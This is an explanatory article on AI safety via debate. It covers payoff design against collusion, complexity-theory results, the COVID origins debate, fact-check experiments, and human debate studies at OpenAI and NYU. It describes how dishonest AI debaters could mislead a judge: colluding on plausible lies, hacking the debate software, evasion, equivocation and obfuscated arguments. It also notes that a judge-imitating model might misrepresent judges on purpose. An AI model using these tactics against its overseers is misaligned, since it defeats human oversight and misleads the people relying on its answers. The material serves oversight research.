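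Suppose each agent gets one point for seeming honest. Alice gives a false answer that the judge already believes, Bob agrees, and both get a point. If Bob exposed her instead, he would still get only one point, and he might lose it if the judge didn't believe him. Both agents therefore do best by telling the same plausible lie. In a zero-sum game, Bob would win by exposing it.

When the debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, two copies of the same model also cannot increase their combined reward by cooperating. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train the critic at Google DeepMind. With more than two sides, a fixed total is not enough to prevent collusion, because two sides can still gain by cooperating and reducing the rewards of the rest.

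The payoff also has to stay zero-sum in practice. Irving and colleagues point out that an agent able to hack the software running the debate could arrange for both sides to win forever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but only before it succeeded.

### Losing narrowly and losing badly

When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has little to lose from a gamble. A losing Go player may start a large fight, which usually makes the final score worse but offers some chance of winning. A losing debater might gamble by searching for a subtle argument that turns out to be important, which would help the judge, or by trying to mislead the judge.

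Irving and colleagues suggest discouraging misleading gambles by having the judge give Alice a score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning if he argues honestly, with an average score of −0.2. He could instead make a misleading claim that has a 30% chance of working and earning him 0.2, but gets him −0.9 if the judge sees through it. The claim triples his chance of winning but lowers his average score to −0.57, so he does better by staying honest unless only winning counts.

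Graded scores deter only tricks that judges usually catch. If the same claim worked 90% of the time, it would raise Bob's average score to 0.09, so graded scores would reward it too. The judge also has to distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one, and the authors weren't sure how to ask people for such scores.

Tournaments already use graded scores to some extent. WUDC judges score each speaker out of 100, and the organizers use the totals to break ties between teams whose rankings have earned them the same number of points. A team that expects to come last in a round therefore still has a reason to speak well.

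### Motives outside the score

All this assumes that debaters care only about their scores in the current debate. Human debaters also have reputations to protect. The National Speech & Debate Association awards its members ranks and jeweled pins for the points they collect, and a debater who invents a source risks further penalties after losing the round. In the 2018 design, each debate is a separate game. An agent may use what it learned from earlier debates, but because the games are zero-sum, a history with the opponent does not change the best way to play.

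Some debaters are loyal to a cause. Radiolab follows Ryan Wash, a Black student from a public school in Kansas City, whose partner Marshana used a round about national service programs to argue that the fast, technical style of debate excluded minority students. The judge could have ruled against them for going off topic. But when one of their opponents told them to go down the hall, where the poetry events were, Wash presented this as proof of their point, and they won. The wish to win doesn't fully explain why someone would choose such a risky argument, especially one that criticizes the competition.

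People may also tell the truth simply because they prefer to. In an experiment like the cat-and-dog game, two honest players can't show whether a lie would have won, so Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random, which forces one player to lie.

Language models may have a similar inclination. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that all their debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, which fits the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But developers had trained these models to be honest, among other things, so a model trained only to win might lie better. The researchers acknowledge that the honesty training may have handicapped the debaters defending wrong answers.

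### When experimenters assign the answers

Many later experiments also assigned sides. In a 2024 project described by Kenton and colleagues (2026), researchers trained debaters that had to defend a wrong answer half the time. This is a good test of the central hypothesis, because if honest debaters beat determined liars, honesty is the better strategy. But it also makes oversight debate more like competitive debate than the 2018 design was, because one side has to defend a position it did not choose.

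Letting a model choose which answer to defend also changes the mistakes the judge has to catch. A model assigned a wrong answer at random often has to defend something it would never have proposed. A capable model that chooses its own answer will be wrong less often, but its mistakes will be ones it found convincing, and a weaker judge may find them convincing too.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied this without running any new debates. They asked the debater model each question directly and treated the debater assigned the same answer as having chosen it. The other debater still had to oppose that answer. They did the same for consultancy and found that a consultant arguing without an opponent convinced the judge about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the chosen answer was right, but much better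 when it was wrong. The researchers suggested testing debates in which both sides could defend the same answer.

### Critics who may agree

Elasky and colleagues tried something close to this. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic then decides whether to agree with the solution. The critic cannot change its position later, and both models can win or lose. The researchers describe this critic as "closer to a verifier than an advocate."

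Some doubt that such a critic is still an adversary and see the procedure as a more elaborate way of grading answers. They argue that oversight research has to test what happens when a debater is trying to win, and that a cooperative critic cannot show whether a hostile one would mislead the judge. A defender of the procedure can reply that a critic forced to object will invent faults in correct answers. Compared with consultancy, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three model pairings where it helped, and the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed about the same.

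Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This is weak support for the doubters, even though a debate without replies resembles a second opinion, because Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one, and their debaters had to disagree. Neither team trained its debaters to win, so neither result shows how debaters would use a rebuttal if their reward depended on it.

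The 2018 rules also let both agents give the same answer, but the agents still compete because the judge has to name a winner. Whether a critic is an adversary therefore depends more on the payoff than on whether it agrees with the proposer. If both agents can win, a critic that agrees may share in the proposer's success, which invites collusion.

One possible compromise would reward the winner and penalize the loser when the debaters disagree. When they agree, it would penalize both if the judge rejects the solution and give neither anything otherwise. A critic that could prove an error would get a higher reward by objecting. But a critic that suspected an error and doubted it could convince the judge might do better to agree, as long as the judge was likely to accept the solution.

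## What the judge must be able to check

Rewards give debaters a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but only if the judge can tell who is right. A judge weaker than both debaters often can't work out the answer, but Irving and colleagues argued that the judge may not need to. They took their argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

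### P, NP and PSPACE

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Sorting a list of names is an example. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Large sudoku puzzles are in NP because a completed grid is quick to check.

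PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is to work out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but there may be more lines than it could ever check.

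To apply this to debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements about it, then answers yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Who speaks | Formula | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | The judge says yes unaided | P |
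| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | Alice can find a statement that makes the judge say yes | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Alice can find a statement that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Both, for a polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | Alice has a good reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

In this analogy, training a model to copy people's answers corresponds to P. Training it on people's ratings corresponds to NP, because people then only have to recognize a good answer. Each further turn of debate adds another quantifier ("there exists" or "for all") and lets the same kind of judge settle harder questions.

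The 2018 theorem is about the last row. Every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind, and the debaters only have to play it out.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that one particular judge, such as a person, could settle every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy and did not expect real models to solve all these problems. They took it as a sign that the models and their training, rather than the judge, could set the limits of a debate.

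### Counting primes

Their example of a question too big for the judge is how many primes there are below some very large number. A smaller case works the same way. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test all 16.

Alice must say how many of her primes are in each half of the range. Bob then picks the half he thinks she miscounted, and she must do the same for that half.

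| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge now tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16, but Bob would then have disputed the first half. As long as her two halves have to add up to her total, a false total means that at least one half is false too. If she had said six and split every range correctly, Bob could have disputed any half and would always have ended at a number she was right about.

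Because each choice halves the range, about 30 choices are enough for a billion numbers. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, Bob would need 100 choices. Counting those primes with the best exact method known in 2018 would have taken around a million billion steps. The judge only has to do 100 additions and test whether one number is prime.

The same halving method can settle a dispute over a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. This protocol works only if the simulation involves no chance.

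### What the judge has to do

The judge in the prime debate has to test the last number correctly, because that test decides the debate. It doesn't need to know how many primes to expect.

The judge also has to follow the rules by checking that Alice's halves add up, refusing to let her change her earlier claims, and deciding by the last number alone. If it accepted seven as a plausible total, or gave Alice credit for the ranges she got right, checking the number 15 would no longer settle the original question.

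Anyone can examine the number 15, too. But many questions depend on material too large for the judge to take in at once, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the entire internet, so Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of it. They add that debate works only if what the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Without such evidence, two debaters can argue forever about whether a hidden coin shows heads.

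The judge may not need to see much of this evidence, because the possibility that an opponent will reveal it also constrains what a debater can claim. In the game with the photograph of a cat or a dog, Alice can state the color of one pixel without revealing it. If she is wrong, Bob can win by using his only reveal to show the judge that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice is right.

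Finally, the judge has to accept "nobody can tell" as an answer when a debater has justified it. Otherwise debaters would have to bluff on questions that are too hard for them or would take too long to argue. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice may claim that the game goes on too long to settle. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If she succeeds, she has justified her claim.

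In the vacation debate, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't regard as canceled by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. If the judge accepts such arguments too easily, every debate will end in one, which researchers would notice. They might miss the opposite problem, in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob can't prove it.

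### Judging without understanding

Understanding the subject is missing from these requirements. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. This tells the judge nothing, so the debaters continue until they disagree about one small inference:

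1. A certain forgetful functor has, as its left adjoint, the free functor from sets to groups.
2. No other forgetful functor exists.
3. No functor has two left adjoints.
4. Therefore, no second free functor from sets to groups exists.

Suppose both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice denies the last. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that if there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, there is only one free functor. The judge doesn't have to know whether the first three statements are true, because if one were false, the debater who stood to gain from that should have disputed it.

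This relies on the debaters knowing where the error is and on their disagreement coming down to logic. If the last disputed point were whether a certain law is fair, the judge would need an opinion about the law.

### How much human judgment a debate needs

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power, which no real model has. An honest model might have to search through every possible solution to win, in which case the theorem would not help in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T, and it wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

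They also wanted to ask people as few questions as possible. In their example, a model drafts a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Alice writes out all the reasoning that supports the contract. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step and the few earlier ones it depends on. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

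Older theorems show that a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful AI with no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that these theorems fail in general when the work depends on something with no exact mathematical definition, such as human judgment. Competition between two AIs makes such verification possible again, which is a theoretical reason to prefer debate to questioning one AI.

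People often disagree about such judgments, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it is flawed. Bob challenges her estimate, and the organizers ask human raters whether the study is flawed. If the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, Alice wins.

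This version works only if small errors in such estimates can't change the final result much. The probability of the final answer must change by less than a fixed number K times the largest error in any estimate, and the number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K. An average of many yes-or-no answers easily meets this condition because one wrong answer hardly affects it, but a result that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even doesn't, since one wrong answer reverses it.

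A constant number of judgments can still be large. When K is 1, the published rules require the raters' share to match Alice's estimate to within 1 in 600, and settling the challenge under those rules takes about 20 million ratings. These figures are meant for a mathematical proof, and a practical system would presumably use a cruder test.

The result is also limited to tasks where a person with enough time could read all of Alice's reasoning and confirm it. It leaves open what happens when nobody could read the reasoning in full. One obstacle there is obfuscated arguments, which contain a faulty step that neither debater can find.

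*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge can inspect and still decide correctly. The paper describes the computation in dispute as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs.

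For a circuit with s gates, this requires the judge to read log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. Doubling the circuit adds only one more. Essentially every problem in PSPACE provably has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't read much less than that. If every bit of an n-bit input can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which bits to read barely lowers this minimum.

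The researchers conclude that the judge needs to check only around 20 bits of a million-bit input. That is close to the minimum for an input of that size, so it is best treated as the favorable case. A circuit with a trillion gates would still require checking only 43 bits.

However, checking three bits against a gate's rule takes no judgment, unlike deciding whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) assume debaters with unlimited computing power and list questions about human values as an open problem. They also don't know whether a judge could read so little of a debate between real language models, or what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

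### When the judge makes mistakes

The proofs count how many human judgments are used but mostly assume those judgments are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that they define the right answer as whatever people decide. That paper instead analyzes a person who questions a single model and sometimes gets a check wrong. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one.

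Suppose a reviewer does each check correctly 95% of the time, and a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each one. If a claim must pass five checks, a false claim is accepted about 3% of the time, but the reviewer's mistakes could cause a true claim to be rejected up to 23% of the time. With ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 40%. Smaller checks help if they are easy enough that the reviewer makes fewer mistakes.

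A judge can decide a debate with fewer checks because an opponent chooses what to check. But if the judge gets that one check wrong, the verdict on the whole debate will be wrong.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI system that is trained by debate and then does AI research inside the company that built it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. One requirement of this safety case is "good human input", meaning that the judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that come up.

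In the sketch, a model trained to imitate human judges decides the debates. The developer therefore has to show that the human judges are not systematically wrong and that the model does not systematically mispredict their decisions. Random mistakes should even out over many debates, but a bias the judges share would not.

The institute suggests holding trial debates on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, and comparing the verdicts with those answers. But people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions without known answers, where researchers can look only for biases they have thought of. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable. The model imitating the judges might also misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

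The institute expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It narrows the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments, and suggests giving judges better tools or letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong.

A debater could also mislead a judge that checks one step at a time by using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. Every step would look valid, but the conclusion would be false. Cross-examination can guard against this by having the judge question separate copies of the debater, which can't coordinate their answers, and penalize contradictions. The debate protocol in the institute's sketch doesn't include cross-examination.

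Some truths may not break down into steps. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognize a disease without being able to give an argument that proves the diagnosis. The institute mentions this kind of knowledge as a possible limit on what debate can settle.

### Weighing a whole debate

An AI judge can rarely decide a debate between people by checking a single step. The speakers don't have to keep narrowing their disagreement, and refuting one argument usually doesn't refute the others. The judge has to read all the speeches, decide how strong each argument is after the replies to it, and then weigh the arguments together. On a factual question, it may also have to combine many pieces of uncertain evidence.

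A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19, with human judges, shows how much can depend on that last step. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by calculating probabilities. He argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer, argued that people caught it from animals. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three sessions lasting about 15 hours in total. The debaters had agreed on the two judges, who had relevant scientific training and spent about 100 hours on the case. Both judges ruled for Miller.

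Rootclaim's method is to estimate how much likelier each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other, and multiply the results. Miller said that a lab leak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the Wuhan market where the earliest known patients worked. Wilf's best evidence was the virus's furin cleavage site, an unusual feature that helps it infect human airways. He said he could have put the chance of it evolving naturally at 1 in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for errors in his own reasoning.

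Wilf blamed his defeat partly on this caution. When the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, wrote, "their result was some average of the two", which favored whoever had given the more extreme numbers. This is the losing side's account, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose the market and the furin site were the only evidence, and each side considered the other's evidence worthless. An undecided judge might take the geometric mean of the two sides' figures, which is a natural way to average odds:

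| Wilf's figure for the furin site | Furin site after averaging | Market after averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | About 4.5 to 1 for a lab leak | 100 to 1 for animals | About 22 to 1 for animals |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 for a lab leak | 100 to 1 for animals | 10 to 1 for a lab leak |

A judge who averaged like this would therefore reward exaggeration. These judges probably didn't. In the estimates that Alexander collected, Miller's final figure for the market was 4,000 to 1 and Wilf's was 2 to 1. Averaging this way would have given about 90 to 1, but the judges chose 2,000 and 1,000, so they seem to have believed Miller. On the furin site, they chose 20 and 25, close to Wilf's own cautious figure, which fits his complaint that they took it at face value.

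Both judges also said that the calculation was secondary to their ordinary reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten, and one doubted that it was appropriate at all. Miller was not the only debater to use extreme numbers. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 during the debate, before any allowance for human error. Miller's most extreme figure, about 10²⁵ to 1, was a joke mocking such numbers, and Alexander apologized for presenting it as serious.

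Probabilities are hard to combine even when each one is estimated honestly. Alexander gives the example of two oddities in the furin site. Someone might put the chance of a laboratory choosing one at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 20. Multiplying these to get 1 in 200 is correct only if scientists who made one odd choice were no more likely to make the other. A judge can't tell whether that is true by checking each number on its own.

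The calculation also fails the stability condition for doubly-efficient debate. Raising Miller's estimate for the market from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 changes it by less than one percentage point but makes the final odds a hundred times less favorable to him. Bob could challenge that estimate before human raters, but even a very large panel might not be able to tell the two figures apart. A language model judging the same debate would also need some way to estimate this probability. No AI judged this debate, so it is not known whether one would average the debaters' numbers.

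### When a few fact checks make things worse

One researcher tested whether letting the judge check some facts could do harm, using debates between AI models about three fictional continents. Each continent had a page-long description, and the 106 questions required combining several facts from it. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, debated each question three times, with one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

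The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. It could not see the description, but it could ask a fact checker whether the text supported a particular statement. The fact checker, another copy of the 70B model, had the text and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
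|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One, more common with the 70B judge, was that the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and got a "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text reported that a government had paid a fine without dispute. The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The fact checker replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

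The 8B judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the fact checker confirmed it, the judge concluded that this debater had the better case.

Checking a fact therefore helps only if the answer depends on it and the judge draws the right conclusion. In the prime-counting debate, the rules ensure that the answer depends on the fact being checked, because Bob chooses the number and Alice's total is rejected if she is wrong about it. The judges in this experiment had to choose for themselves what to check from everything the debaters had said.

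The wrong "no" answers may be partly due to a flaw in the experiment that a better fact checker would fix. For the 8B judge, the increase with a single check was also small enough to be due to chance. Both models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger judge might choose better questions. The 70B judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, although the researcher tried that in only 39 debates.

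## What experiments with human debaters have shown

In 2018, AI systems conversed too poorly for researchers to learn much from watching them debate. People could take their place if they knew something the judge didn't. Irving and colleagues used this idea in their cat-or-dog game, in which only the debaters see the photograph. The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for an AI system's extra intelligence.

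The researchers put the game on a website, where debaters could write to the judge and draw rectangles to show which part of the photograph they meant. They found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game, but they played informally and left formal experiments for later. They conceded that a skeptic could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. To test this, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's first answers are often biased and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias.

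A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI proposed a research program of this kind. In a passage that Packt Hub quoted, they wrote that machine learning was "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks", so they suggested that people play the debaters for now. Researchers could learn which rules help a human judge, then apply them to AI debaters. Much safety research at the time used video games and simple simulated worlds, but Irving and Askell thought that problems with human judgment might appear only in realistic conversations, such as those about questions of value. Because the experiments require no machine learning, Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help run them.

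### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, partly with paid contractors. The debaters argued over tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a worse one and could lie. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

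At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers tended to rush, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. So the team gave up statistical comparisons and studied how the dishonest debaters were winning.

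Dishonest debaters often won by evading questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered, and the debaters repeated their best arguments instead of narrowing their disagreement.

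The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. The next round covered only one of those objections, and the last round decided the whole debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Liars then began to exploit ambiguity. A debater can't define an unfamiliar physics concept precisely in 250 characters, so a liar could make a vague claim early on and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the debate after the claim. Because human debaters can't be copied, one version of the rules used teams of two, and a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed claim answered the questions.

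Some dishonest debaters made only true claims but arranged them to suggest a false answer. The researchers therefore let the honest debater move the argument to whether the claims supported the answer. They also accepted only judges who answered all five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, which showed that the debate questions would be hard for them.

One tactic survived all these changes. A liar could make an argument so large that neither debater could find what was wrong with it.

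### Debates about a story

Researchers at New York University later ran the kind of statistical comparison that the OpenAI team had abandoned. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take a long time to read.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to search the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations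 and the two arguments.

The quotations helped judges, but the arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that often fooled hurried readers and that careful readers also found most tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them because they were misleading. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result, since pilot judges did about equally well with one minute and with two.

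The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, in which ten writers added counterarguments. The researchers selected the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The counterarguments didn't help either. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments, and 72.2% with the counterarguments as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain if they were less than 75% sure, the arguments made almost no difference to how often the judges were wrong.

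The following year, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection and got a positive result. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they heard from only one adviser. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. Nineteen people took part in 413 sessions, of which 154 were debates between people and 96 were consultancies with a human adviser. The rest used GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

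The main difference from the earlier experiments is that the judges couldn't read the story at all.

| | One round of arguments | With counterarguments | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Form of the debate | Two separate arguments | Two arguments and two replies, all written in advance | A live exchange, with questions from the judge |
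| Comparison | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | One adviser |
| Right answers in the comparison | 73.3% | 74.8% | 74% |
| Right answers with debate | 71.7% | 72.2% | 84% |

The first column covers the half of the questions described above.

The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Parrish and her co-authors tested whether arguments help someone who can also search the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps someone who depends entirely on experts. Their judges usually began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance, so they had much more room to improve. An AI system's supervisor may be in either position, depending on how much of the evidence they can examine themselves.

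Since quotations alone helped in the first experiment, they may account for much of the 84% too. Michael and colleagues had no judges who saw the quotations without the arguments. However, consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, and the consultants' judges still did worse. The amount of evidence therefore doesn't explain debate's advantage over consultancy.

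The later experiment also had more skilled debaters, who could respond to each other and to the judge. Judges decided when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score, and they learned the right answer afterward. Any of these differences might matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Parrish's second study shows only that one written reply from each side was not enough.

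The ten-point advantage over consultancy is also less certain than it looks. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

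When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. In a third of cases, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could correct the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would be an easy fix. In consultancy, judges usually went wrong because they couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and dishonest advisers won 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues infer that better debaters would make debate more accurate and consultancy less so, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

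### Arguments with an error nobody can find

When a question is about a story, an honest debater can look for the relevant passage and quote it. The OpenAI team's physics debates had no such text, and in them the team found a problem it did not solve. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls it the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a few wrong steps among many right ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

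The team wrote out arguments of this kind as trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each claim was supported by smaller claims, and at the early branches the team could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. The only way they knew to find it was to check every claim.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number, but a small one shows how it works. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. It is not, because it equals 89 × 97. Imagine, though, that neither debater can factor a number of this size, as is the case for numbers with hundreds of digits. They can still run a quick test that shows that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both know the right answer. Alice says that 8,633 is prime and supports this with a list:

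1. 2 does not divide 8,633.
2. 3 does not divide 8,633.
3. The same is true of every other number up to 92.

She can stop at 92 because any larger factor would have to be paired with a smaller one. Her list has 91 claims, 90 of them true. Bob knows that one is false but has to guess which, so he has a 1 in 91 chance of choosing 89. If he chooses any other number, the judge will find Alice's claim about it correct. For the 617-digit number that Barnes and Christiano use, the list would have more than 10³⁰⁰ claims.

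In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. He could know this because the 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Liars can use the same trick on other subjects. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a claim A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If both were true, F would be true, so one of them is false. Bob can't tell which one without knowing whether A is true. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true when A is false.) Alice can then defend both claims in the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. There are four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, with exactly one false claim in each case.

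A dishonest debater defending a wrong answer looks for claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and are about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater either has a true one to defend or has established several false ones that make the wrong answer easy to support.

### Why "I can't find the flaw" proves nothing

Bob is telling the truth when he says that Alice's argument must contain a mistake that he can't find, but a liar could say the same about a correct argument.

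| | Alice's long argument is correct | Alice's long argument is obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob says | "There is a mistake, but I can't find it" | "There is a mistake, but I can't find it" |
| What the judge finds when checking a step | The step is right | The step is almost always right |
| Who should win | Alice | Bob |

If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob can't point to a mistake, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge rules for Bob in that case, he can defeat any long argument just by saying it contains a mistake. Checking steps at random helps little, because if an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, checking ten steps gives a 1% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 500 to have an even chance.

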